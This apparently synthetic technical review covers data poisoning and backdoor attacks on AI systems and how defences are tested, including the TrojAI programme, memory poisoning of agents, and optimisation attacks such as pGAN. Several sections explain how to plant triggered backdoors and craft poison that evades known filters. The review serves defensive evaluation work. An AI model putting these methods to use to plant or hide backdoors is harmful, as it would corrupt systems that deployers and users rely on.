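# Testing Defences Against Data Poisoning With Automatically Generated Attacks

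## Poisoning attacks, defences and hand-written test scenarios

In a poisoning attack, someone plants harmful material in data that an AI system learns from or later reads as its own knowledge. The attacker can place the material in a dataset, on a web page or in a document folder and wait for the system to take it in, without breaking into the running system. In the earliest known case, in 2006, researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to produce offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it after less than a day.

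*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes three kinds of poisoning attack by what the attacker wants. Indiscriminate attacks make a model worse for everybody, targeted attacks cause errors on a few inputs that the attacker picked beforehand, and backdoor attacks plant a behaviour that appears only when a certain input feature, the trigger, is present. Older sources also call a backdoor a trojan. Backdoors have attracted far more defensive work than the other kinds. They are hard to find because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model does well on them.

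### Where the poison goes in

NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks on the training stage, and classifies tampering with documents that a model reads at run time as indirect prompt injection. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to include corrupting the memory or document store of an agent (a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a database). The broader definition is more useful for testing defences, because defenders have to consider every place where untrusted text can be stored.

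Pre-training data is the earliest such place. Developers collect more of it from the public web than anyone can read. NIST explains that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and put new content there. Fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a job, relies more on people to write example answers or rate existing ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that outside contractors often supply this data and that an attacker could join them, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web.

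After training, an attacker can target three more places: retrieval stores, agent memory and tool descriptions. A retrieval store is a collection of documents that a system searches before it answers. An agent's memory holds records of earlier tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, which presents a benchmark for memory poisoning, identifies four routes by which text can reach that memory. In MINJA, an attack covered in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, the attacker uses only queries to make the agent store malicious records, which the agent later retrieves for a victim. Tool descriptions are short texts from which an agent learns what a tool does and how to call it. They usually come from the tool's maker, and NIST lists third-party plugins among the dependencies that AI adds to the software supply chain.

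Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and deleting the data afterwards does not undo the change. Poison in a data store, a memory or a tool description does not change the weights, so examining the model will never reveal it. Deleting the poisoned entry usually ends the attack.

### A running example

Suppose an online retailer fine-tunes a language model to answer its customers. It has few transcripts of its own, so it buys 20,000 example conversations from a vendor, who pays contractors to write them. One contractor slips in 200 conversations in which a customer mentions "the spring catalogue" and the assistant grants a refund without asking for an order number. After the retailer trains on the full dataset, its model follows the refund policy unless a customer writes that phrase.

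The free refund is the backdoor and the phrase is the trigger. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish concrete triggers, such as an inserted string, from meta-triggers, which are properties of the text that don't depend on any single word, such as an unusual sentence structure. The contractor could have used polite complaints about late parcels as a trigger, and a search for suspicious phrases would not have found it.

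The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. If the retailer sends 500 refund requests that contain the phrase and the model grants 450 of them without a check, the rate is 90%. The rate depends on what counts as success. *A Survey on Agentic Security* gives AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories and knowledge bases, a success rate of 81.2% for getting the poison retrieved and 62.6% for the complete attack.

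The attacker needs a high success rate, but the model must also behave normally when the trigger is absent, or somebody will notice. Souly and colleagues measure this with clean accuracy, on inputs without a trigger, and near-trigger accuracy, on inputs with a similar but different trigger. If the model also gives money away to people who mention the summer catalogue, its backdoor is imprecise and the retailer is more likely to discover it.

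A defence's detection rate is the share of attacks, or of poisoned models, that it flags. If a tester prepares 40 poisoned versions of the purchased dataset and a filter flags 30, its detection rate is 75%. This figure means little without the false alarm rate, because a filter that flags every dataset, clean or poisoned, would score 100%. The detection rate also differs from the share of poisoned examples that a filter removes. A filter that removes 160 of the 200 bad conversations protects the retailer only if the remaining 40 are too few to plant the backdoor.

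### Where defences act

Defences act at four points, the earliest of which is the training data. Cinà and colleagues reason that poison has to differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, so a filter can look for examples that stand out and remove them. The retailer might look for clusters of unusually similar conversations. According to NIST, such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks, so the contractor has a reason to keep the number of bad conversations low.

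After training, a defender can inspect the model, and some methods do this by trying to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a pattern that reliably makes the model give the same wrong answer for a batch of inputs. If a very small pattern is enough, it probably resembles a planted trigger. Another approach trains a second model to tell poisoned models from clean ones, which can require thousands of example models.

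Defenders can also try to repair a poisoned model by pruning parts of the network, retraining it or fine-tuning it on data they trust, but the results are hard to predict. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned models on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which deliberately planted backdoors survived clean safety training.

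Finally, a defender can check inputs and outputs while the system is in use. An input check might alter a message slightly several times and see whether the answer stays suspiciously fixed. For outputs, NIST recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting what its outputs can do. The retailer could use an ordinary program that refuses to pay any refund without a valid order number. This would stop the attack even if nobody knew that the model had a backdoor, but it would not stop an attack that makes the model insult customers.

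There are other ways to classify defences. Cinà and colleagues count six classes, because they separate trigger reconstruction from other inspection and add robust training, which changes the training procedure so that a few examples cannot sway the result. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and notes that those acting after training rely on access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. The retailer may have both, but a firm that rents its model through an online service often has neither.

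### What one hand-written scenario fixes

The usual way to test a defence is to attack it with scenarios written by hand. Each scenario has to specify at least the entry point, the trigger, the target behaviour and the amount of poison. A curated scenario set is a fixed list of attack cases that people wrote or checked by hand. It is easy to read and repeat, and it allows a fair comparison between two defences because both face the same cases.

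In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested one specific scenario. The entry point was pre-training data, the trigger was a set string, and the target behaviour was gibberish after that string. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tried 100, 250 and 500 such documents on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With three repetitions of each configuration, the scenario required 72 trained models.

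A hand-written list of scenarios can cover only a small share of the possible attacks. Suppose the retailer's security team distinguishes five entry points, twenty triggers, ten target behaviours and four amounts of poison. That makes 5 × 20 × 10 × 4 = 4,000 combinations, and a list of fifty scenarios covers 1.25% of them. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because many combinations make no sense and a careful author picks the ones that matter most. If neighbouring combinations behaved alike, fifty good choices might well be enough.

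However, they often behave differently. In the experiment just described, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 succeeded at every model size, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A list with only the smaller number would have made the models look safe. The same is true of defences. NIST cites a finding by Severi and colleagues that some established data filters were ineffective against the poisoning of malware classifiers when the attacker left the labels correct.

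People who write lists of attacks by hand also tend to include kinds they have already seen. Fendley and colleagues observe that nearly all published work poisons data by inserting or substituting text, and that deletion has received little study. Few lists include, for example, an attack in which a contractor quietly removes every conversation where the assistant refuses a refund.

### The 2022 count of defences against attacks

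Cinà and colleagues showed this unevenness by reviewing more than 70 defences, mostly for image classifiers, and tabulating the kinds of attack each defence's developers had tested it against. Some of their counts follow. "Optimised" means that the attacker computes the poison instead of choosing it by hand.

| Kind of attack | Example or description | Defences tested against it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, patch trigger | A small fixed pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign | Around fifty |
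| Backdoor, semantic trigger | A natural feature, such as sunglasses or a smile | Eleven |
| Backdoor, patch trigger, optimised poison | Computed changes to the training images | One |
| Targeted, optimised poison, labels altered | Errors on a few chosen inputs | One |
| Indiscriminate, optimised poison, labels left correct | General loss of accuracy | None |

Only about one sixth of the defences had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Only one of the defences that check inputs while the model is in use had been tested this way.

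These counts include every test, whether or not the defence succeeded, so fifty entries do not mean that patch triggers were a solved problem. Part of the imbalance is probably also due to age, because the study of backdoors began with patch triggers in 2017 and most optimised backdoors came later. Still, a defence tested only on sticker triggers gave its users little reason to trust it against sunglasses triggers.

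The survey also covers defence-aware attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence they will meet and which many papers call adaptive. There were few of them, and they repeatedly targeted the same defences. All three of the defence-aware backdoor attacks listed in the survey broke Neural Cleanse. Cinà and colleagues found no coherent benchmark for defences and called for one.

The table predates most work on language models, but the imbalance remained in March 2025, when NIST wrote that most backdoor mitigations had been designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

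### Attack generators

An attack generator is a program that produces poisoning attacks from a specification, without a person writing each one. Each of its three parts affects what a test using the generator can find.

The specification sets what the generator may vary and the limits it must stay within. For the retailer, it might require the generator to poison only the purchased conversations, alter at most 200 of them, aim for a refund without an order number, and use any phrase of up to six words as the trigger. The generator will not produce attacks that the specification leaves out. With this one, it would never produce an attack triggered by polite complaints about late parcels, because that trigger is a kind of message rather than a specific phrase.

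The second part is how the generator produces attacks within those limits, and the third is its rule for accepting or discarding them. The retailer could sensibly fine-tune a model on each poisoned dataset, and keep the attack only if its success rate reaches 80% and the model serves ordinary customers as well as a clean one does. Without such a rule, a defence would be credited with stopping attacks that never worked. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in a US government programme on backdoor detection, whose evaluators held back models that missed their accuracy criteria.

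The rule has two drawbacks. Every check of a training-data attack needs a training run, whereas checking a poisoned document in a retrieval store takes only a few queries. A strict threshold also discards weak attacks, even though a backdoor that works one time in five could still cost the retailer a lot of money.

Generators differ most in how they produce the attacks. A sampling generator draws the settings of each attack at random from ranges in the specification. An optimisation generator computes the poison that best serves the attacker's goal, which can include evading a known defence. A language-model generator uses a language model to write the poisoned text, often over several attempts, with each result guiding the next attempt.

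## Sampling attacks at random from a set of parameters

A sampling generator is the simplest kind to build. The retailer's list of parameters might have five entries: the trigger phrase (500 candidates), the number of poisoned conversations (25, 50, 100 or 200), the phrase's position in the customer's message (start, middle or end), the target behaviour (a refund, a discount code or an insult), and whether the phrase also appears in some harmless conversations. One sampled attack might use 50 poisoned conversations to make the model give a discount code to anyone who ends a message with "blue envelope". The retailer's staff would only have to write this list to get 36,000 possible attacks.

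The largest use of this approach is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. NIST and three other institutions built poisoned and clean models, and contracted research teams built detectors, programs that take a finished model and return the probability that it contains a backdoor. Reese and colleagues explain that many organisations buy or download a model and never see its training data. Each test case in TrojAI is therefore a complete trained model. IARPA's web page *TrojAI* gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

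### From parameter list to poisoned model

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) illustrated the basic attack with a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker adds a few stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels each one as a speed limit sign.

TrojAI's first rounds automated this procedure. A program placed an object, such as a traffic sign, on a background photograph, added a coloured polygon to some of the images as the trigger, and changed their labels. The parameters describe how this attack can vary. A trigger can affect every class of object or only one, and two triggers can send the same class to two different wrong labels. Some triggers work only in one part of the image or only in one colour. For example, a polygon might cause an error only if it is red. To teach the model such conditions, the evaluators also put triggers on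 images where they should have no effect and left those labels correct. The trigger could also be a colour filter over the whole image, which the evaluators called an Instagram trigger. Filters do not fit the assumption, made by many methods that reconstruct triggers, that a trigger is a compact patch.

Other parameters describe the model and its training, such as the network architecture, the number of classes and the amount of simulated fog and rain. In the February 2021 round, each model had 60 parameters, with 38 general ones and 11 for each of up to two triggers. By September 2022, each model could have up to four triggers and had 141 parameters.

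Reese and colleagues describe a process that was only partly random. Each dataset had a "design of experiments" built into it, which was meant to show what makes backdoors hard to detect. Chance still decided some things, including the starting weights of models trained from scratch and the position of a trigger phrase in a text. Whether the values are planned or random, no person composes the individual attack. Planning does make the results easier to interpret. In February 2021 the evaluators had not controlled the fog and rain settings, low values far outnumbered high ones, and they could draw no firm conclusion about fog or rain.

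Training takes the most compute, with a simple image classifier needing 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. The evaluators still trained models from scratch whenever they could, because models with different random starting points end up with very different weights. Models fine-tuned from a common source stay close to it, so a detector can compare them with the source to find odd changes. Training language models from scratch would have taken too much compute, so the evaluators fine-tuned them instead. Detectors that examine the weights were better suited to fine-tuned models, while those that reconstruct triggers worked better on models trained from scratch.

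For example, in a language-model round from April 2024, the evaluators varied the learning rate (four values), the share of poisoned data (1% or 2%), the batch size (4 or 8), the number of passes through the data (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16), and whether training changed all the weights or only a small add-on. They also picked a trigger phrase and a target phrase, and decided whether the target came immediately after the trigger or anywhere after it. Without counting the choice of phrases, there were 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 320 possible combinations. A poisoned model entered the round only if every trigger in it had an attack success rate above 95% and the model scored above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The evaluators trained 209 models for this round, and the finished round contained 24.

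### Public, sequestered and holdout models

The evaluators divided the accepted models, clean and poisoned, into three sets. They published the training set so that teams could build and tune their detectors on it. The second was a sequestered test set, which the evaluators never showed to the teams. The third, a holdout set, was also secret, and the evaluators used it to check whether teams had adapted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. They produced 19,264 models for these sets, about half of them with backdoors. The proportions changed between rounds.

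| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | None |
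| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | None |

The training sets were deliberately made smaller, so teams had to build detectors that relied less on the details of a particular round.

To enter, a team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a single file, called a container, and sent it to NIST. NIST ran the detector on a machine with no network access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. Sending out the test models would have been simpler, but Reese and colleagues point out that people could then have studied the models by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic detection. The drawback was that research code, which usually runs with its author watching, had to run unattended.

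At first the programme scored detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model scores about 0.69, and a team beat an early round by scoring below 0.345. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of being poisoned adds a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 90%, so teams worked hard on adjusting their probabilities. In a December 2022 round, one team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the lowest cross-entropy, although another of its submissions was better at telling poisoned models from clean ones. The programme later added ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen poisoned model above a randomly chosen clean one, which ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

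### Detectors on models from other rounds

A detector can do well on hidden models and still depend on peculiarities of the round it was built for. To find out how common this was, Reese and colleagues took the detectors from three image-classification rounds, round 2 (August 2020), round 3 (December 2020) and round 4 (February 2021), and ran each one on the models from the other two. They could not include other tasks because a detector built for image classifiers does not run on, for example, a text model. Several teams did poorly even on the round they had entered. The others produced the following results.

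| Built for | Team | Own round | Other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Slight success on 3, poor on 4 |
| Round 2 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Slight success on 3 and 4 |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Good | Poor on 2 and 4 |
| Round 3 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Slightly worse than ARM-UCSD | Slightly better than ARM-UCSD |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Several submissions good on 2, none on 4 |
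| Round 4 | TrinitySRITrojAI | Good | Poor on 2 and 3 |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Some submissions good on 2 and fair on 3 |

Reese and colleagues count the growing range of the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detectors as a success for the programme. The improvement was on earlier rounds, whose training models were already public when the team built its later detectors. No detector in the table did well on a round later than its own. A company needs that kind of transfer if it uses today's detector on next year's models.

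The evaluators also compared each detector's results on the training, test and holdout models of round 4. After a weak start, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers made three submissions that did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and the team beat the round. In the examples that Reese and colleagues examined, results were often better on training models than on test models, but not significantly better on test models than on holdout models. Teams had overfitted to the training models, but there was no sign that they had extracted information about the test set from their scores.

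Sequestering therefore worked as intended, but it hides only the individual models. All three sets in a round came from the same generation process, so a detector tuned to that process has an advantage on the hidden models too, though it can lose that advantage in the next round.

### Which parameters affected detection

Generated attacks come with a complete record of their parameters, so evaluators can look for the parameter values that detectors handle badly. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues selected the 14 detectors that met their minimum scores, ten from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and four from TrinitySRITrojAI. For each detector they trained a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions about a model's parameters, to predict when the detector would be right. They then used Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each parameter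 affected the detector's accuracy.

| Parameter | Average shift in detection accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Trigger fraction (how much of the data carries the trigger) | 8.4 |
| Having a single trigger | 8.1 (Perspecta-PurdueRutgers only) |
| Number of classes | 5.4 |
| Length of training | 4.7 and 4.1 (by team) |
| Simulated rain | 3.7 |
| Simulated fog | 2.4 |
| Background images | 0.9 |
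| Model architecture | 0.5 |

The small figures at the bottom are good news, because a detector that worked only with certain architectures or street scenes would be of little use. The larger ones need more care. Reese and colleagues contradict themselves on the trigger fraction. They write that detection gets harder as more of the data carries the trigger, but they also list lower fractions among the difficult cases, so only the size of that effect is safe to use, not its direction. The finding about single triggers has better support, since a separate analysis by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, using a different method, also found models with two triggers easier to detect. One team's detectors were more sensitive to low numbers of classes and the other's to high numbers, probably because the teams used different methods.

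Some results changed direction between rounds. Detectors did worse on less accurate models in February 2021, but on more accurate models in September 2022. It is hard to say why, because both the detectors and the models had changed and the evaluators could not set a model's accuracy directly. Training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data mattered in many rounds.

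The most useful findings concern particular triggers, where detectors had weaknesses that the overall scores did not show. In a round from January 2022, on models that summarise text, the selected detectors were right in about 86% of cases overall but only 32% when the model had one particular type of trigger phrase. Every model with that trigger is poisoned, so the detectors missed about two thirds of them. In a round from May 2021, on models that pick out names in a text, one type of trigger reduced the detectors' accuracy from 90% to 47%.

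In the September 2022 round, detection accuracy on poisoned models dropped by more than 20% when none of the triggers was an Instagram filter. Filter triggers were easier to detect than small polygons, which was surprising because they broke an assumption behind many detectors and should have been difficult to catch.

### What a few hundred samples cover

For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues estimate that the parameters they had selected and could control allowed about 900 million different models. They analysed around 300, or 0.00003%. Even at five hours each, training all 900 million would take one graphics card more than 500,000 years.

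Coverage is better than that percentage suggests. If a defence fails on a share *p* of all possible attacks and a tester draws *n* attacks independently at random, the chance that none of them exposes the weakness is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, however many possible attacks there are. With 300 draws and a weakness covering 1% of attacks, that chance is 5%. About half of TrojAI's models were clean, so 300 models contain only about 150 attacks, which raises the chance to 22%. If the weakness covers 0.1% of attacks, 150 draws will miss it 86% of the time.

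Random sampling is therefore good at finding broad weaknesses, but it finds narrow ones only by luck. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker who knows of a narrow weakness can use it every time.

Sampling also covers combinations of settings well. People who write scenarios by hand often start from a typical case and change one thing at a time, so they rarely test two unusual values together. With 150 random attacks and two parameters of five values each, each of the 25 pairs turns up six times on average. Coverage falls quickly as parameters are added. Three such parameters have 125 combinations, which turn up about once each on average, and four have 625, most of which never appear.

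A single failure is also hard to interpret. In a September 2024 round on game-playing agents, the selected detectors had an accuracy of 29% on models with one trigger pattern, but this figure came from only 17 results and had a margin of error of about 22 points. There were 17 selected detectors, so the results probably all came from one model, and something other than its trigger pattern could have caused the low accuracy. The April 2024 language-model round had 12 test models for 16 parameters, and Reese and colleagues did not attempt a sensitivity analysis.

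To fill the gaps, they used SMOTE, which creates new cases by interpolating between existing ones, to choose which additional models would balance a dataset. This helps to spread the samples more evenly, but interpolation cannot produce a kind of attack that the dataset doesn't already contain.

### People still write the list

TrojAI's parameter lists left out some kinds of attack, which could not be produced by drawing more samples. In the text rounds, the triggers were characters, words and short phrases. Reese and colleagues write that the programme did not explore triggers that affect a whole text, the equivalent of a colour filter over an image.

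The list changes only when people notice a problem. People compiled the first set of trigger phrases by hand, and in the early language-model work the model learned to answer one fixed phrase with another. These backdoors were too easy to find. After training on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", a model given the word "mercury" would always complete the phrase, so a detector could recover the trigger one word at a time. The evaluators then used an open Llama model to write poisoned examples in which the assistant answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product. The poisoned models invented advertisements that were not in their training data, but the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase.

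A mistake in the process can also affect a whole round. The sentiment round of March 2021 was the largest, with 2,664 models. Teams solved it immediately, and some of its supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned, so the evaluators left it out of their sensitivity analysis.

Someone who writes fifty scenarios by hand has to think of each attack. With a sampling generator, they still have to think of the ways attacks can differ, but this is less work and produces many combinations that nobody would have thought of.

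### Other kinds of AI and language models

TrojAI covered text models, game-playing agents and malware detectors as well as image models. Reese and colleagues conclude that detection methods generalise poorly between such domains. The general idea of a method may carry over, but the teams had to do significant work each time to adapt it. Results also differed widely. In an August 2023 round on agents that cross a grid with lava in it, the 19 selected detectors had an average ROC-AUC of 0.989. A year later, in a round on models that classify Windows malware, no detector met the evaluators' usual minimum scores, and the five they selected after lowering those minimums averaged 0.72.

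In the first of two detection rounds on large language models, in April 2024, the best four detectors separated the poisoned models from the clean ones perfectly, but there were only 12 test models and their backdoors used fixed phrases. In the second round, in October 2024, there were 136 test models and every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. Every detector also had a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than it would have got by giving each model a 0.5 probability of being poisoned.

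Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. They say there are too many possible inputs to search, and that a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The October 2024 results fit this judgement, but the programme's evidence for it is thin. Only 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models, the biggest had nine billion parameters, and the programme did not test agents built on them. Because large language models are expensive to train, the evaluators had the fewest samples of the models with the widest range of possible triggers.

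## Computing the poison by optimisation, with and without knowledge of the defence

An optimisation generator searches for the narrow weaknesses that random sampling finds only by luck. It starts with some poison, measures the damage, and changes the poison step by step to increase it. Researchers developed this approach in the 2010s to find out how much harm a small amount of poison could do in the worst case.

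### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Let *T* be the clean training data, *P* the poison, and *E* a separate set of clean examples. The loss *L* is a number that rises as a model's answers get worse, and *w* stands for the model's weights. An attacker who wants to make the model worse for everybody has to solve this problem:

choose *P* to maximise *L*(*E*, *ŵ*(*P*)), where *ŵ*(*P*) is the *w* that minimises *L*(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*)

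The second part is ordinary training. The developer, who does not know about the poison, looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together. In the first part, the attacker picks the poison that makes those weights do worst on *E*. The problem has two levels because the attacker's optimisation contains the developer's.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) gives the version for targeted attacks. The inner level stays the same, but the attacker picks one input and a wrong label for it, then looks for poison that minimises the trained model's loss on that pair. A backdoor fits the same pattern. In the refund example, the inputs would be messages about the spring catalogue and the wrong answer would be a refund.

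The inner level makes the problem slow to solve, because the attacker has to retrain the model after every change to see whether the change helped. If the contractor could fine-tune a copy of the retailer's model in one hour and needed 1,000 attempts, the search would take about six weeks.

An attacker needs fewer attempts if they compute a gradient, which shows how to move each poisoned point to increase the damage. To compute it, the attacker must work out how the trained weights would change if a point moved slightly. For simple models, the implicit function theorem gives this change, but the calculation involves a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) used a network with about 1.3 million weights to tell handwritten digits apart, and the matrix for that network would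 have about 1.8 trillion entries. Some methods avoid writing out the whole matrix, but they still require a long calculation at every step. Deep networks also have many good sets of weights, and the random starting point affects which one training reaches, so poison that works on one training run can fail on the next.

Muñoz-González and colleagues review earlier solutions to this problem. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues solved it for support vector machines, a fairly simple kind of classifier. Mei and Zhu extended the approach to similar models in 2015, and a 2017 method that estimates the gradients extended it to still more. None of these methods was practical for deep networks with large training sets, where even a small fraction of the data can mean thousands of poisoned points.

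Later attacks on deep networks replaced the exact problem with an easier one. According to Geiping and colleagues, MetaPoison simulates only a few steps of training, on several models at different stages. Feature collision attacks alter the poisoned images until the model's internal representation of them resembles that of the target image. Gradient matching alters the images until training on them would push the weights in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label. These are all approximations, so a defence that stops them may still fail against the worst possible poison.

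### pGAN and the balance between damage and detection

Muñoz-González and colleagues used pGAN to avoid repeated training. pGAN builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into data such as pictures of digits, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a picture is genuine. pGAN adds a copy of the classifier that the attacker wants to damage.

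The generator produces points that all carry a label of the attacker's choice, such as "5", and the discriminator learns to separate them from genuine 5s. The classifier trains on a mixture in which a fraction λ of the points comes from the generator. Two quantities describe how well the discriminator and the classifier are doing:

*V* = average of log *D*(*x*) over genuine points + average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over poisoned points

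*W* = −[λ × average loss on poisoned points + (1 − λ) × average loss on genuine points]

Here *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the point *x* is genuine. With *G* for the generator and *C* for the classifier, training solves

min over *G*, max over *D* and *C*, of α*V* + (1 − α)*W*

Updates to the discriminator raise *V*, updates to the classifier raise *W*, and updates to the generator lower a weighted sum of the two. Lowering *V* makes the poison harder to detect, and lowering *W* makes learning harder for the classifier. The weight α sets the balance between them. At α = 1 the system is an ordinary GAN that imitates genuine data, and at α = 0 detection has no effect on the generator's updates.

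The generator can affect *W* only through the poisoned points, so it learns to produce points labelled "5" that the classifier tends to classify as a 3. The two-level problem instead measures damage on clean examples. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe pGAN at α = 0 as a suboptimal approximation of the exact attacks, but it needs much less computation. The discriminator and classifier received four small updates for each update of the generator, so the classifier adapted to the poison without a full training run after every change. Once trained, the generator can produce as many poisoned points as the attacker wants.

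The fraction λ has to be large while pGAN trains, even if the attacker plans to inject only a little poison. If λ is small, the poison barely affects the classifier, so almost all of the generator's feedback comes from the discriminator. The resulting poison is well hidden but does little harm.

The main experiments used two pairs of similar classes. One pair was the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the other was sneakers and ankle boots from a similar collection of clothing images. The attacker knew everything about the target system, which is unrealistic but tests the worst case. The defender used 500 trusted examples of each class to build a filter that dropped any training point too far from its nearest trusted neighbours. The distance threshold kept 95% of genuine points.

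At α = 0.1, poison that made up 40% of the training data raised the error on the digits from 2.5% to more than 12%. Higher values of α produced weaker attacks. The clothing classifier was harder to poison, although its error without an attack was higher, at 4.75%. When α was at least 0.1, the filter removed a smaller share of the poisoned digits than of the genuine ones. The generator produced few unusual images, so its fakes looked more typical than many real digits.

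Few attackers control 40% of a training set, but a narrower attack needed only 4%. On a classifier for all ten digits, it raised the share of 3s classified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%. The overall error rose only slightly, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have missed the change. The damage from indiscriminate attacks shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

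Muñoz-González and colleagues compared pGAN with a simpler attack that changes the labels of genuine images, choosing those closest to the other class so that they would be hard to detect. pGAN did more damage. The researchers did not compare it with the exact two-level attacks, which needed too much computation for networks of this size, so the experiments don't show how close pGAN came to the worst case. The experiments also date from 2019 and cover only small image classifiers.

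### Adding a known filter to the problem

The generator in pGAN trained against a discriminator that stands in for detection in general, not against the filter that it later evaded. An attacker who knows the actual defence can mount a defence-aware attack by adding that defence to the optimisation problem as a constraint. If a filter gives each point *x* an anomaly score *s*(*x*) and removes points that score above a threshold *t*, the attacker looks for the most harmful poison for which *s*(*x*) ≤ *t*. Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker can make poison using any measure of anomaly that a defender can use to find it.

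To see how this affects a test result, suppose a dataset contains 95 clean numbers between −3 and 3, with a mean of 0, and an attacker adds five more to raise the mean. The defender's filter drops any number more than 3 away from a fixed centre of 0.

| Poison placed at | Poisoned points removed | Shift in the mean without the filter | Shift with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
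| 2.9 | 0 of 5 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

A tester who tried only attacks with poison at 10 would report a detection rate of 100%. With poison at 2.9, the rate falls to 0%. Yet the filter has still limited the harm. Without it, the attacker could place the five points at 1,000 and shift the mean by 50, whereas with it no choice of five points can shift the mean by more than 0.15. A tester should therefore report the damage as well as the detection rate. (For some defences, researchers can prove a limit of this kind, which a later section covers.)

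The limit depends on how much poison the attacker can add. If 40 of the 100 points were poison at 2.9, the mean would shift by 1.16. The limit also holds only if harm grows with distance. The contractor's 200 conversations could all pass a filter for unusual data and still plant the full backdoor, so capping how unusual each conversation can be might not limit the refunds.

For real models, the search already takes a lot of computation, and the constraint adds more. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which Koh and colleagues got past filters by solving the two-level problem repeatedly and adjusting the constraints each time. The adjustment matters because many filters learn what is normal from data that may itself contain poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues built pGAN partly because this search takes so much computation.

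### Attackers who retrain with the same defence

Some defences change the training procedure instead of removing data, so the attacker has no threshold to stay under. Geiping and colleagues built one in 2021 that runs an attack generator inside training. At each training step, it randomly splits a small batch of images into "poison" (about three quarters of the batch) and "targets". It alters the poison images so that the current model would learn wrong labels for the targets, then trains the model on all the images with their correct labels. To save time, it used five optimisation steps per batch, compared with 250 in the full gradient matching attack.

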